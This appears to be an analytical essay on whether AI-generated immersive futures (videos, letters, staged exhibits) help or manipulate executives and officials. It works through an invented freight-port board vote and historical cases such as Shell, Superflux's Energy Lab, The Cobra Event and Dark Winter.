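# Emotionally immersive AI-generated futures and the manipulation of decision makers

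## What an immersive AI-generated future is and how one is made

An immersive future is a depiction of a possible future that its makers want an audience to feel as well as understand. It might be a news bulletin dated 2032, a letter from a dockworker of that year, a product nobody sells yet, or a room of actors behaving as if it were the middle of this century. Strategists, designers and campaigners show these to decision makers, meaning the executives, board members, investors and public officials with authority over the choice. Making them used to require illustrators, actors or a film crew, but generative AI can now write the letter and generate the video for the bulletin at little cost.

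People make this material because it gets attention that a table of figures does not. Critics worry that its vividness can also lead a board to make a decision it has not thought through. They call this manipulation, meaning influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person's judgement, but people disagree about exactly what makes it wrongful.

An immersive future is a scenario that somebody has given a face, a voice or a room. A scenario is a structured account of one way things could unfold, normally one of a set. Unlike a forecast, it makes no claim about how likely that outcome is, but an immersive future is easy to confuse with a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to plan around. In *The Futures of Everyday Life*, the futurist Stuart Candy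 (2010) concedes that each added detail makes a scenario less probable, even though it may make the scenario feel more plausible.

An immersive future, unlike an advertisement, need not promote something its sponsor sells, though a strategy team that wants its project approved is also selling something. It also differs from a deepfake of a real event, which creates a false record of the past or present, so that viewers believe a politician said something or a port burned down. Viewers of a bulletin set in 2032 know that 2032 has not happened, so it cannot mislead them in quite the same way, but it can still mislead them about who made it or how much research lies behind it.

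### Where the practice comes from

Scenario planning is the oldest of the methods involved. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes it as preparing for the future without trying to forecast it. The paper uses the definition given by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who called a scenario a hypothetical sequence of events that focuses attention on causes and decision points. The method became well known through its use at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. Shell's planners wrote several futures, from one in which producer states restricted supply to one in which no crisis came, so its leadership had already worked through a disruption when the 1973 embargo arrived. Analysts want each scenario to be plausible (it could happen, even if it probably won't), internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation expects. The set should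 also contain structurally different futures rather than variations on one base case.

Design fiction came out of design and science fiction. Julian Bleecker defined it as "making things that tell stories" in Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009). The novelist Bruce Sterling gave Slate (2012) a more technical definition, "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change", and added that design fiction "tells worlds rather than stories". Both have in mind a prop that implies a changed world around it. Accounts differ on who started the practice. *Generative AI and News Consumption* (Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Sterling's 2005 book *Shaping Things*, while Sterling, in a remark that Near Future Laboratory (2025) quotes, credits Bleecker with inventing the term. Sterling told Slate that trying to convince people that a non-existent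 thing really exists is not design fiction but a hoax and a fraud.

A diegetic prototype is an object that exists only inside a story but works perfectly there ("diegesis" is film scholars' word for the world of the story). Kirby (2010) introduced the term in *The Future Is Now* with the example of the 1981 film *Threshold*, in which a surgeon implants a permanent artificial heart and the patient walks out of hospital without complications. Robert Jarvik, who designed the film's heart, modelled it on the Jarvik-7, which surgeons implanted in a living patient in December 1982. Kirby argues that such props have an advantage even over real prototypes, because the script guarantees that they work and the film-makers leave out scenes that would make them look risky. He calls them "pre-product placements". The heart in *Threshold* was close to advertising, since Jarvik had a real device that needed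 public acceptance.

Experiential futures extend the idea from props to whole situations. Candy (2018), in *Felt Futures*, defines them as the design of "situations and stuff from the future", intended to bring about insight and change. The founding case is Hawaii 2050, a public event in August 2006 that opened a planning process for the state legislature. Candy's team staged a different future Hawaii in each of four rooms, and up to 150 people at a time spent half an hour in each room. In the first, two corporations debated each other for the governorship and the audience served as electors. In the second, guards processed the audience as refugees from drowned atolls and had them swear an oath to a puppet monarchy. The other two staged a back-to-nature society and a posthuman clinic. Experiential futures can also reach people who have not chosen to attend an event about the future. Candy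 and Kelly Kornet, writing in the Journal of Futures Studies in 2019, describe how Candy and Jake Dunagan put up signs in Honolulu's Chinatown telling passers-by that Starbucks and luxury flats were coming.

### How a team makes one

*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, is the fullest recent account of the process in companies. It covers Fazer, a Finnish food company, and Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits. It describes the steps clearly enough, but two of its four authors work at those companies, so its praise for the results comes from people who did the work.

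A team begins by choosing which assumptions to challenge. Ramirez and colleagues call the beliefs executives already hold the "ghost scenario". Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the business took for granted. Unum's planners drew theirs from strategy documents, board minutes and a survey of the executive team, and settled on two: how far AI would replace or create jobs, and how far government would intervene in the labour market. Language models helped mainly with research at this stage. Unum's staff used them to find sources on each topic, then read the sources themselves.

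Software can also widen the choice of futures. Abdelwahed and colleagues say a workshop usually yields three to five narratives. Their program uses logic-based planning to list every outcome that a model of the subject can reach within a set number of events. For conflicts among six countries, there are 32,768 conceivable combinations of wars, and the program found that eight could be reached within five events. The group also ran it on shipping routes, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. The outcomes it listed for the Suez Canal included the closure in March 2021 and the rerouting of container ships away from the Red Sea in late 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The researchers wrote their model after these events, so hindsight may have helped.

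A language model then drafts the narratives. Unum's team gave a model four scenarios, the ghost and three alternatives, and asked for vivid narratives of life in Britain in 2040. Fazer's team gave a model workshop descriptions of 200 to 300 words and told it to make them "more captivating". The team also asked the model for a second opinion, including reasons why a given future might not be plausible. Making a text more captivating increases readers' absorption in it, which psychologists study as narrative transportation. The second opinion gives readers reasons to question the text, but a team in a hurry could easily skip it.

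AI models draft much better than they did a few years ago. Wu, Yu and An (2022), in *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond*, gave 20 Chinese students the early model GPT-2 to help them write about work in 2040, and the students had to build their stories around its "messy and unexpected" output. Current models write fluently, although Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that their scenarios are often inconsistent and sometimes contain fabrications. Price is hardly a constraint. Google Cloud lists text from its Gemini 4 models at $20 per million tokens (word fragments) from December 2026, so a one-page letter would cost a few cents at most.

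Then the team turns the text into things people can see, hear or hold. Kiskola and colleagues made 12 short design fictions about AI news apps. They used ChatGPT to tighten the stories, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion to generate the pictures, and ordinary design software to make the mock screens. They cut the 12 to six and showed those to experts to provoke discussion. Near Future Laboratory (2026) has offered a "Newspaper From An AI Future" alongside a seminar that turns the AI 2027 forecast into everyday objects.

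Video has changed most. In early 2025, Unum's team made a three-minute AI video for each of its scenarios. By November 2026, synchronised sound was standard in video models and clips lasted 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), so a three-minute film takes six to 12 clips. General-purpose models can now run the whole production. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 深眸财经, describes a creator who gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction and got back a finished film. The model did the research, wrote the script, produced a cloned voice-over and an on-screen presenter, and edited the film. The same article mentions a promotional video that cost $2.

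Published prices are consistent with this. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* put an earlier group of models at between $4.20 and $30 per minute of video. Adi (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing*, gives about ten cents a second for Google's August 2026 model at modest resolution, or $18 for three minutes. Google cut the price by 30 per cent with the next version in November, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. This hands-on comparison is also a useful corrective to launch-day demonstrations. Its testers complained of a lead character whose face changed between shots, shop signs in garbled Chinese characters, and having to pay again for every failed attempt. Most of these problems would affect a drama set in a busy port but not a bulletin with one newsreader at a desk.

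All of these steps involve tailoring the future to its audience. A team that starts from the ghost scenario has already fitted its futures to a few particular people, and Ramirez and colleagues regard this as the strength of the method. AI makes revision easier. 深眸财经 reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 builds video out of computer code, so a team can change a slogan or a chart by editing only a few lines. Ramirez and colleagues describe one set of scenarios for a whole executive team, but nothing technical now prevents a team from making a different film for each director. Interviews and board minutes would supply much of what the team needed to know, because records of what executives assume often show what worries them as well.

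The last step is a session with the decision makers. Unum's strategy team showed its scenarios to the executives in March 2025 and had them work out the risks and opportunities under each one, ahead of a board deadline in May. Ramirez and colleagues report that the videos prompted good discussion and left less room for misreading than text, but they give no measurements. They also estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce narratives and videos by 40 per cent at Unum and 50 per cent at Fazer.

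Newer tools could make a session responsive. gen-ai.news' *Visko launches Orbis, a new real-time AI video model* (2026) describes a system that streams video continuously and changes it as new instructions arrive, so a facilitator could answer a director's "what if" question on screen. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page lists a sister model, Genie, that generates worlds users can explore. Hawaii 2050 needed two theatre troupes and a crowd of volunteers to do anything comparable. People still make the decisions that shape a session most, such as how many futures to show, what to tell the audience about them and how long to wait before a vote.

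### A board vote on automated ports

In an invented example, a freight company's board must vote on spending €400 million on automated ports. The company's strategy team shows the directors two AI-generated items set in 2032, a news bulletin and a letter from a worker. At the Google price above, three-minute bulletins for three separate futures would cost about $54 before retries, so production cost is no reason to show only one future. Researching three properly would still take weeks of staff time. The team could run the session in four ways.

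- Version A: the team labels the material as invented and AI-generated. It shows three futures with the sources behind each, and the board votes a week later.
- Version B: the team labels the material in the same way but shows a single future, and the vote follows at once.
- Version C: the team hands the board a generated document and passes it off as a rival's leaked plan.
- Version D: the team labels the material, but has tuned the bulletin and the letter to fears that it knows the chair to have.

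## The case that leaders must feel a future in order to judge it

Many people who make immersive futures believe that the freight company's directors would make a worse decision about the ports without them. The directors can learn from a spreadsheet that automation would end, say, 600 dock jobs and save millions of euros a year, but not what living in the port town would be like afterwards. A director who has no sense of that is missing something relevant to the vote.

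### What feeling adds to the figures

The argument starts from the complaint that leaders read about the future and then do nothing. Most companies that write scenarios struggle to base real decisions on them, according to the management magazine strategy+business. Candy and Dunagan (2016) blame an "experiential gulf" between abstract futures and life as people live it, and call it a main reason foresight has had so little influence on mainstream thinking in half a century. Shell ran into the problem early. It brought in Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor, to try to win the attention of its most senior executives, and he concentrated on telling plausible stories about how the business world might develop (Harvard Business Review, 2013).

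Wack only partly supports this case, though. The consultancy Rohrbeck Heger quotes his complaint that most scenarios merely put numbers on obvious uncertainties, such as an oil price of $20 or $40, and so "are not helpful to decision makers". This complaint is at least as much about shallow analysis as about missing emotion.

Anab Jain, co-founder of the London design studio Superflux, says in a TED interview, *How to re-spark your imagination* (2024), that senior leaders who see data about the future "don't necessarily leap to a decision around investment". One reason she gives, in Superflux's transcript of a 2017 talk, *Why We Need to Imagine Different Futures*, is that people treat their future selves as strangers, like a drinker who orders another round and leaves the hangover to tomorrow's self. An experience today can make that later self harder to ignore, and the memory of it may last.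 Jain expects visitors to a staged flat of the future to remember it and draw on it the next time they think about homes and climate change. Candy quotes the psychologists Benoit, Szpunar and Schacter for a similar idea, that people can store an imagined scenario in long-term memory and later use it as a substitute for real experience. That would be an advantage over a slide deck, but people would rely on the memory just as readily if the scenario were wrong.

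Practitioners often confuse the claim that figures fail to motivate leaders with the claim that figures leave out information. The first claim assumes that somebody already knows what the leaders ought to do. Jain, for example, introduces her work in the TED interview by asking listeners to imagine a room of ministers whom they are "trying to get" to invest in renewable energy, and an advertiser could describe a customer in the same way. Only the second claim supports the view that feeling improves judgement.

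Some philosophers have defended the claim that emotions carry information. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that emotions are judgements about value. A parent who fears for a child believes that the child is in danger and that the child matters a great deal. Because beliefs can be true or false, fear can be reasonable or unreasonable, and a parent who learns that the child is safe has a reason to stop being afraid. Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, applies this idea to technological risk. She argues that sympathy, indignation and fear help people notice moral features of a risk that a cost-benefit calculation tends to leave out, such as who bears it and whether they agreed to it. Roeser grants that emotions can mislead, and wants people to reflect on them rather than simply act on them.

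In the port example, the dockworker's letter might make directors notice that the people losing their jobs had no say, and that a crane operator of 55 is unlikely to find other work in the town. A briefing paper could state each point in a sentence. Practitioners reply that directors would read those sentences without grasping how much they matter, which is plausible. But even then, the letter could help directors understand only how bad an outcome would be for the people in it, not how likely that outcome is or whether voting against the ports would prevent it.

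### The Future Energy Lab

Superflux put the argument into practice for the government of the United Arab Emirates. The energy ministry and the prime minister's office asked the studio to help cabinet ministers and other decision makers experience several energy futures and stress-test the consequences of each, to inform policy up to 2050. The result was the Future Energy Lab, which the prime minister attended along with policy makers and the heads of utilities. A foresight company, Rorosoro, supplied an energy simulator and a role-playing game. The fullest description of the rest of the lab is Superflux's own, *The Future Energy Lab* (2017).

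The studio used the ministry's econometric projections to build a model city on which participants saw five future worlds. The worlds differed in their use of renewable technology, their transport networks and social habits, and whether households traded energy with one another. A separate screen tracked a happiness index, energy diversification, affordability and sustainability, and participants could also see how each world changed costs and carbon emissions. The lab therefore gave ministers figures as well as an emotional experience.

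Superflux also made objects for each world. They included a souvenir model of the Desert Falcon, a magnetic-levitation train from Abu Dhabi to London, and the Order of the Emirates, an award for climate champions. Visitors could walk up to a holographic adviser and hear about a payment plan for the "Tomorrow Fund", an investment in their children's future. For the "Business As Usual" world, in which the country went on burning fossil fuels, the studio mixed samples of the air of 2020, 2028 and 2034. The samples contained the combination of particulates, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and ozone that Superflux considered most likely, given climate and emissions projections.

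In her 2017 talk, Jain describes showing a group around one of the sustainable futures. A participant told her that he couldn't imagine people giving up their cars for public transport, and that there was no way he could tell his own son to stop driving. The studio had prepared for this reaction. Jain led the group to an object that gave off vapour from the air samples, and she says one whiff "brought home the point that no amount of data can".

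It isn't clear that smelling the air addressed the man's objection. He had doubted that the sustainable future was achievable, and he could have been right about that even if the alternative was as unpleasant as the air suggested. The smell gave him a strong reason to wish he was wrong about drivers, but no evidence that he was. He would have needed to hear about places where drivers did switch to trains, and what it took.

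The samples may also have been too strong. Superflux calls them "noxious stuff, impossible to inhale even a small amount", but people in Emirati cities breathed the air throughout 2020. If the 2020 sample was close to that description, it was wrong, and it misled ministers about what three more years of inaction would do. Superflux gives no concentrations, so outsiders can't compare the samples with what monitoring stations later recorded. The claim that feeling conveys information depends on details like this, because an exaggerated smell misinforms people just as an exaggerated number does.

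Only one of the five worlds had foul air, and Superflux describes nothing comparably unpleasant in the others. The Tomorrow Fund did acknowledge that a future could be expensive, but through a helpful hologram that explained deductions. Otherwise, participants saw the drawbacks of the greener worlds as numbers on a screen. Jain's central argument is that numbers don't move leaders. If she is right, a display that lets people smell one future's harm but only read about another's is biased, however many futures it contains. A defender could answer that pollution really would be worst under business as usual, and that making unequal futures feel equally bad would also mislead. That is fair, but a proportionate display would still have let ministers feel whatever was worst about the greener worlds.

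Superflux calls objects like these "speculative evidence". In *Can Speculative Evidence Inform Decision Making?* (May 2017), Anab Jain argues that governments treat data as if it were evidence in itself. Data leaves out whatever nobody measured, such as the "shy voters" whom pollsters missed before the Brexit referendum, and it carries the biases of the people who collect and interpret it. Ethnographers accept artefacts and life stories as evidence about the present, and Jain proposes that designers can build artefacts from data, weak signals and people's experiences to serve as evidence about several futures.

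The criticism of data is reasonable, but "evidence" is too strong a word for the air samples. Jain herself quotes Brendan Clarke, a lecturer in the history and philosophy of medicine, who says data becomes evidence when it stands in "a particular testing relationship with a hypothesis". The air samples don't meet this definition. Superflux made them from the projections, so they illustrate the projections but can't test them. They would have smelled just as bad if the projections were mistaken.

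### Did the lab change Emirati policy?

Superflux says that the lab created "immediate, actionable insights" towards the country's National Energy Strategy 2050, which the government announced soon afterwards, with $163 billion for renewables. In the 2017 talk, Jain says the announcement came the next day. She rightly adds the caveat, "We don't know what part our future experiences played in this decision". In her May article she was less careful and described speculative evidence as a catalyst for "directly informing energy policy".

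The dates are strong evidence against a large effect. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, unveiled the strategy on 10 January 2017, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils UAE Energy Strategy for the next three decades* (2017), but officials had been working on it since 2014. The UAE government's slides, *UAE National Energy Strategy 2050*, date the data collection, modelling and scenario planning to the period up to spring 2016. Officials compared five scenarios, from business as usual to a maximum-effort one called Climate Force, and ranked them on an index that weighted energy security at 40 per cent, affordability at 30, and sustainability and happiness at 15 each. A scenario named 50@50 ranked first under every variation they tried in economic growth, population and gas prices. Its 40 per cent cut in energy demand against business as usual became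 the strategy's target. The energy minister was already planning in October 2015 to invest $35 billion in clean energy by 2021, according to PE Media Network's *UAE to invest $35bn in clean energy by 2021*.

Officials and Superflux also describe the lab's purpose differently. The officials' slides present it as a game for testing targets and scenarios they had already created. They invited 36 organisations and set up six tables, including one each for regulators, the private sector and the public voice. A later energy ministry presentation, MOEI's *UAE's National Energy Strategy* (2021), describes the game and a visualisation tool as the government's means of launching the strategy. If the lab was part of the launch, it can hardly have been the origin of the plan. Neither set of slides mentions Superflux or the air. The state news agency's report of the announcement, published as Emirates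 24/7's *VP unveils UAE energy strategy for next three decades*, omits the lab and credits the strategy to a joint effort by the country's energy authorities.

*UAE to invest $163 bn to diversify energy* (2017), a news story from the day of the launch, links the money to renewables, as Superflux does. But the state news agency reported that the 600 billion dirhams ($163 billion) would go towards meeting growing energy demand, from a mix that included 38 per cent gas and 12 per cent "clean coal" in 2050. If smelling the results of burning fossil fuels had persuaded the ministers, it is odd that they adopted a plan that included gas and coal.

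None of this rules out a smaller effect. Superflux must have dealt with officials for some time before the event, and a minister who had smelled the air may have defended the targets harder afterwards. Showing this would require drafts of the strategy from before and after the lab, or the ministers' private rankings of the five scenarios at both points. Better still, the organisers could have shown half of the participants the model city and the figures without the air. A difference between the two halves would show that the air changed minds. Showing that it improved their judgement would take a further test, such as whether those who smelled it could say more accurately what each policy would cost and achieve.

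### Cases that use generative AI

The mid-sized manufacturer in a story told by George Shinkle, a professor at UNSW Business School in Sydney, is closer to the freight company. Its supply-chain scenarios were bland and assumed business as usual, according to *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, an article in the school's own magazine, UNSW BusinessThink. The firm used AI to turn them into a vivid worst case, a year-long geopolitical blockade, which "finally jolted executives into investing in local sourcing ...". Shinkle doesn't name the firm or say how much it spent, and nobody measured whether the story did more than a plain memo would have. The word "finally" implies that the executives should have invested, but buying locally often costs more, and whether it is worth the extra cost depends largely on the odds of a blockade.

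Shinkle and his co-authors have designed a procedure for weighing such odds. It rates each scenario from one to five on probability, repercussions for the current business, urgency and disruption to strategy. Managers then compare the total with the amount of risk their organisation can bear and is willing to take, and choose a response that ranges from priority action to ignoring the scenario. A year-long blockade might score high on everything except probability. The anecdote doesn't establish whether the manufacturer's executives went through these steps after their jolt or went straight to the investment, so the story may have prompted an analysis or replaced one.

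The World Economic Forum's *Why organizations need to experience the future* (2026) makes similar claims for FutureSlam, a workshop format that combines AI with improvised theatre. Groups write their own scenarios, then compare them with ones an AI agent has generated from the same trends. Improvised scenes follow, and within 90 minutes participants experience a future as a simulated news broadcast. The format builds on a "scenario game" that more than 40 foresight experts tried as a prototype in Ingolstadt, according to Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt. About 30 people from industry and civil society took part in a FutureSlam in Stuttgart in January 2026. The article promotes the method, and the benefits it lists are those participants reported: new perspectives on their work, a better grasp of foresight methods and ideas to take back. It gives no figures and mentions no resulting decisions.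 The most promising feature for judgement is that groups commit to their own scenarios before they see the AI's, which has little to do with emotion. This order prevents the AI from setting the terms of their thinking, while the comparison may raise something they had avoided.

Only the Swedish study, *Co-Creating the Future with AI* by Persson, Amann and colleagues, measured anything. Its participants were ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company that was planning its future recycling system. Two groups each chose one direction for each of seven themes, such as product design or energy prices. A facilitator fed the choices to ChatGPT, which drafted a scenario set in 2045 for each group. The managers then discussed both scenarios. They had already worked on two others that the researchers had prepared in the same way. The discussion was useful partly because ChatGPT had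 presented some trends as good news and some managers thought they were bad.

Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 4.0 that the workshop had given them new perspectives, 4.3 that ChatGPT had added value, and 3.8 that they had begun to feel ownership of the scenario they made. They remembered their own scenarios slightly better than the others (3.8 against 3.4). There was no comparison group, and the researchers who ran the workshop also wrote the survey. They call the study a possible pilot. The study also has little to do with immersion, since the scenarios were a few paragraphs of flat prose and whatever the managers felt came from taking part.

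Persson and colleagues checked whether people might favour a future because they had helped to write it. Half of the respondents picked their own scenario as the one that best captured the future, and the researchers concluded that making a scenario doesn't bias people towards it. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because picking at random from four scenarios would give a quarter. Half is, if anything, a hint of bias, though six people are too few to tell. This matters for boards because a team that wants a project approved has an incentive to let the directors co-write the future that favours it.

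### The verdict on the four versions

A supporter of this position would approve of version A, with its three labelled futures, and would mainly want to check that the directors could feel the drawbacks of each. The week's delay should do little harm because, if practitioners are right about memory, the directors will still remember what they learned from the bulletins when they vote.

Version B falls short by the argument's own standard. The directors learn what it would be like to live through one future but know the alternatives only as figures, if at all, which leaves them with the ignorance that immersive futures are meant to remove. A practitioner who cares mostly about getting leaders to act would see less wrong with Version B.

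Version C fails because the feeling depends on a false belief. Directors alarmed by a rival's leaked plan are afraid of something that doesn't exist, so on Nussbaum's account their fear is mistaken, however strong it is.

Version D is harder to judge, because the position doesn't object to tailoring itself. If the chair fears a strike and automated ports would probably provoke one, a bulletin about a strike directs that fear at a likely effect of automation. If the team picked the fear for its strength and it has little to do with the ports, the chair learns nothing about the ports from the bulletin. The team began with the chair's fears rather than the ports, so a defender of feeling should reject version D unless the team can show that the two are connected. The chair would find it hard to tell whether they are while watching.

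## The case that absorbing stories are a poor basis for strategy

Sceptics and practitioners agree that immersive futures can move leaders who ignore figures, and sceptics distrust the method for that reason. If research fails to persuade a board to spend €400 million but a film based on that research succeeds, something other than the research has persuaded the board.

### Why craft is not evidence

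The argument is that how strongly a story grips people depends on its craft, meaning its characters, pacing, detail and sound, and not on how likely its events are. A well-written improbable future can be more gripping than a badly written near-certainty, so people can't judge from a story's grip whether its events will happen. A director of the freight company who thinks a strike is more likely because the bulletin about it was so gripping has changed her mind for a reason that isn't evidence.

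Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes the point exactly:

odds after the film = odds before × (chance of a film this gripping if a strike is coming ÷ chance of one if it isn't)

If the team could have made an equally gripping film in either case, the fraction equals one and the odds should not change. A director who put the chance of a strike at 10 per cent before the film should still put it at 10 per cent afterwards.

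The second step is the weakest. A team that researches its scenarios and drops the implausible ones will make gripping films about likely futures more often than about unlikely ones. If it did so twice as often, the director should raise her estimate from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent after watching one. But the team's research would justify that increase, and she could have read it instead. Generative AI probably weakens the link between gripping films and likely futures, since a team can now make a polished film about a future that nobody has researched.

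Labeling the story as fiction doesn't help, because everyone on the board already knows that a bulletin dated 2032 isn't real. A director can still raise her estimate of how likely a strike is after reading it. Psychologists have looked for this effect in experiments on vividness. Investors may have reacted similarly in February 2026, when shares fell after Citrini Research published an openly fictional memo dated 2028.

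The psychologist Paul Bloom gives reasons to doubt that feeling is a good guide to how bad an outcome would be, which is all that supporters of immersive futures may claim for it. In *Against Empathy* (2016) he compares empathy, in the sense of feeling what someone else feels, to a spotlight that picks out one identifiable person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He also argues that empathy is insensitive to numbers, since the suffering of a thousand people doesn't feel a thousand times worse than the suffering of one. Bloom cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about a girl called Sheri Summers, who was waiting for a treatment to ease a fatal illness. Participants asked to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim.

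The dockworker's letter is this kind of spotlight. It shows the directors one crane operator who loses his job, but no letter describes the worker who would have been crushed by a falling container in 2031 if the quay had not been automated, and who will never know he benefited. The team could generate letters from the winners too, but then the number of letters would depend on the team's choices and not on how many people gain or lose. Bloom's argument doesn't answer Roeser's complaint that cost-benefit tables tend to omit who agreed to a risk.

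### The novel that reached a president

The usual example of fiction setting policy is Richard Preston's thriller *The Cobra Event*, published in October 1997. In it, a lone scientist attacks New York with a virus engineered from smallpox, the common cold and an insect virus. It makes its victims chew off their own lips and fingers.

Wright (2007), a historian critical of the biodefence lobby, gives the fullest account of how the novel reached Bill Clinton. At a private gathering in late December 1997, Clinton asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could combine smallpox with another virus. Venter said it was possible and told him to read the novel. Clinton then asked senior officials and members of Congress to read it and tell him what they thought. Crowley, reviewing *Germs*, reports that Clinton pressed it on Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, among others.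 John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, answered that the scenario was "theoretically plausible".

Hamre did not address the odds in his answer, which some virologists thought too generous. C. J. Peters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said of the fictional virus, "No way in hell it would work", according to MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998).

On 10 April 1998, with his Cabinet listening, Clinton asked seven outside experts whether fears of bioterrorism were plausible. They assured him that they were, and afterwards proposed spending almost $2 billion over five years. In June he asked Congress for about $300 million more for defence against biological and chemical terrorism. The request included $51 million for a civilian stockpile of medicines, and he signed roughly that sum into law in October, according to TIME. In *Bioterrorism*, the health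 secretary, Shalala (1999), put her department's preparedness spending at $158 million that year and said the president wanted $72 million more. She opened the article with Preston's novel and conceded a few lines later that the likelihood of an attack was "entirely unknown".

Critics noticed quickly. The cartoon *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998* (Rall, 1998) had Clinton explain that "The book is far more frightening than the memo", and joked that lobbyists had caught on, with Clinton's aides slipping other novels onto his reading list. That November, MIT Technology Review accused the "merchants of fear" of goading the administration into its request. It compared some 6,000 deaths a year from Ebola, Lassa and similar viruses with 3 million from tuberculosis in 1997, and pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had attempted at least nine biological attacks and failed every time. Those failures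 are relevant evidence of how hard such weapons are to use. The death counts are less useful because they can't include a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Rall's joke about lobbyists was close to the truth. Wright reports that Richard Danzig, a navy official who had long wanted stronger biodefences, helped Preston gain access to the government and offered literary suggestions. Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service and another advocate, also advised Preston. Young then helped choose the panel of seven experts and served on it. Clinton may have thought that the panel was an independent check on the novel, but Young had helped with both the novel and the panel.

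It is harder to establish how much the book changed. Clinton read it, passed it round and questioned officials about it. In an interview that January, published in Public Papers of the Presidents as *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he said that Preston's sources had seemed "fairly credible" to him. He also said of novelists who imagine the future that "sometimes they're right; sometimes they're wrong". But he listed real attacks first, including the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and Aum Shinrikyo's release of sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Clarke, the White House counter-terrorism coordinator, also traced the policy to the Tokyo attack and to Iraq's weapons in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999).

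The order of events supports them. Congress had authorised $42.6 million for domestic preparedness in 1996. In October 1997 a Pentagon advisory panel recommended an extra $1 billion for chemical and biological defence. Clinton also asked Venter about smallpox before he started the book.

Later versions of the story tend to leave this out. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) dates the administration's push from when the novel reached the top of the president's reading list. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* describes Clinton as "reportedly" reading a novel and then pushing for a stockpile. A president frightened by a thriller is more memorable than an advisory panel, so the anecdote has probably spread because it is memorable, which is also why sceptics distrust stories. The book most likely made Clinton move faster on something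 his government was already doing.

Paul Pillar, then deputy director of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, later wrote that the focus on worst-case attacks "skewed priorities and misdirected resources". Wright quotes him recalling that emergency exercises always featured a chemical or biological attack, never a conventional one. Al-Qaeda used truck bombs against two American embassies in August 1998 and airliners in 2001.

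### Dark Winter

Clinton's officials also used invented emergencies on one another. In the spring of 1998 Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told Richard Clarke to frighten the Cabinet into caring about germ weapons, as Clarke had frightened him. Clarke had a geneticist devise a hybrid virus, then had about forty senior officials respond to its spread across California and the Southwest in an exercise. They found they had little idea what to do. According to Wright, the exercise did not address whether anyone could make such a virus or would want to use it.

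Dark Winter, held on 22 and 23 June 2001, was a more elaborate version. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president and other well-known figures played his advisers, before more than a hundred observers. The players learned of a smallpox outbreak in Oklahoma City and had 12 million doses of vaccine to contain it. Simulated news reports showed them dying patients and riots at vaccination sites. By the end of the scenario, they had no vaccine left and more than a thousand people were dead.

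Andrew Lakoff's *Unprepared* explains how the organisers arrived at this result. They studied 34 European smallpox outbreaks and used the transmission rate from the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia. They chose that rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. No decision open to the players could have prevented disaster.

Lakoff argues that the exercise was needed because a mass biological attack had never happened and nobody could credibly estimate its likelihood. Advocates of biodefence could describe the consequences of an attack, but their descriptions didn't make officials feel any urgency. Acting out the emergency gave officials an experience to draw on in place of a historical record. After watching the video of the exercise, the chairman of one congressional committee said he had felt as if he were in the middle of a movie. He asked his staff how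 the players had finally got the outbreak under control, and the staff told him that the players hadn't contained it.

The players did learn some true things about how badly the country would cope with an attack. Vaccine was in short supply, and there was confusion over whether governors or the president should command the National Guard in a quarantine. But the death toll followed from a transmission rate that the designers had picked for its effect. Neither these weaknesses nor the death toll showed how likely an attack was.

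Dark Winter's organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and congressional leaders. Senators watched a presentation of the exercise during the anthrax attacks that autumn, and one called it "riveting and instructive" (U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-431*). Lakoff also notes that the government later paid for a nationwide programme of similar exercises, as participants had urged. But Dark Winter shouldn't be credited with the much larger rise in biodefence spending. September 11 and the anthrax letters came within four months of the exercise, and Congress would probably have spent heavily after a real attack even without a simulation.

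### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI systems that take over AI research and then surpass people at almost everything. People wrote this scenario and backed it with research supplements, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 readers. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy". The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it engaging. His co-authors credit him with the fun parts and themselves with the boring ones, so the storytelling in *AI 2027* is unusually easy to separate from the research.

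Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look*, but it is much less clear what he did as a result. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The group behind the scenario has since called for a verified slowdown agreed between the two countries. Some readers of a story about a race with China may come away fearing the race itself, while others may fear losing it.

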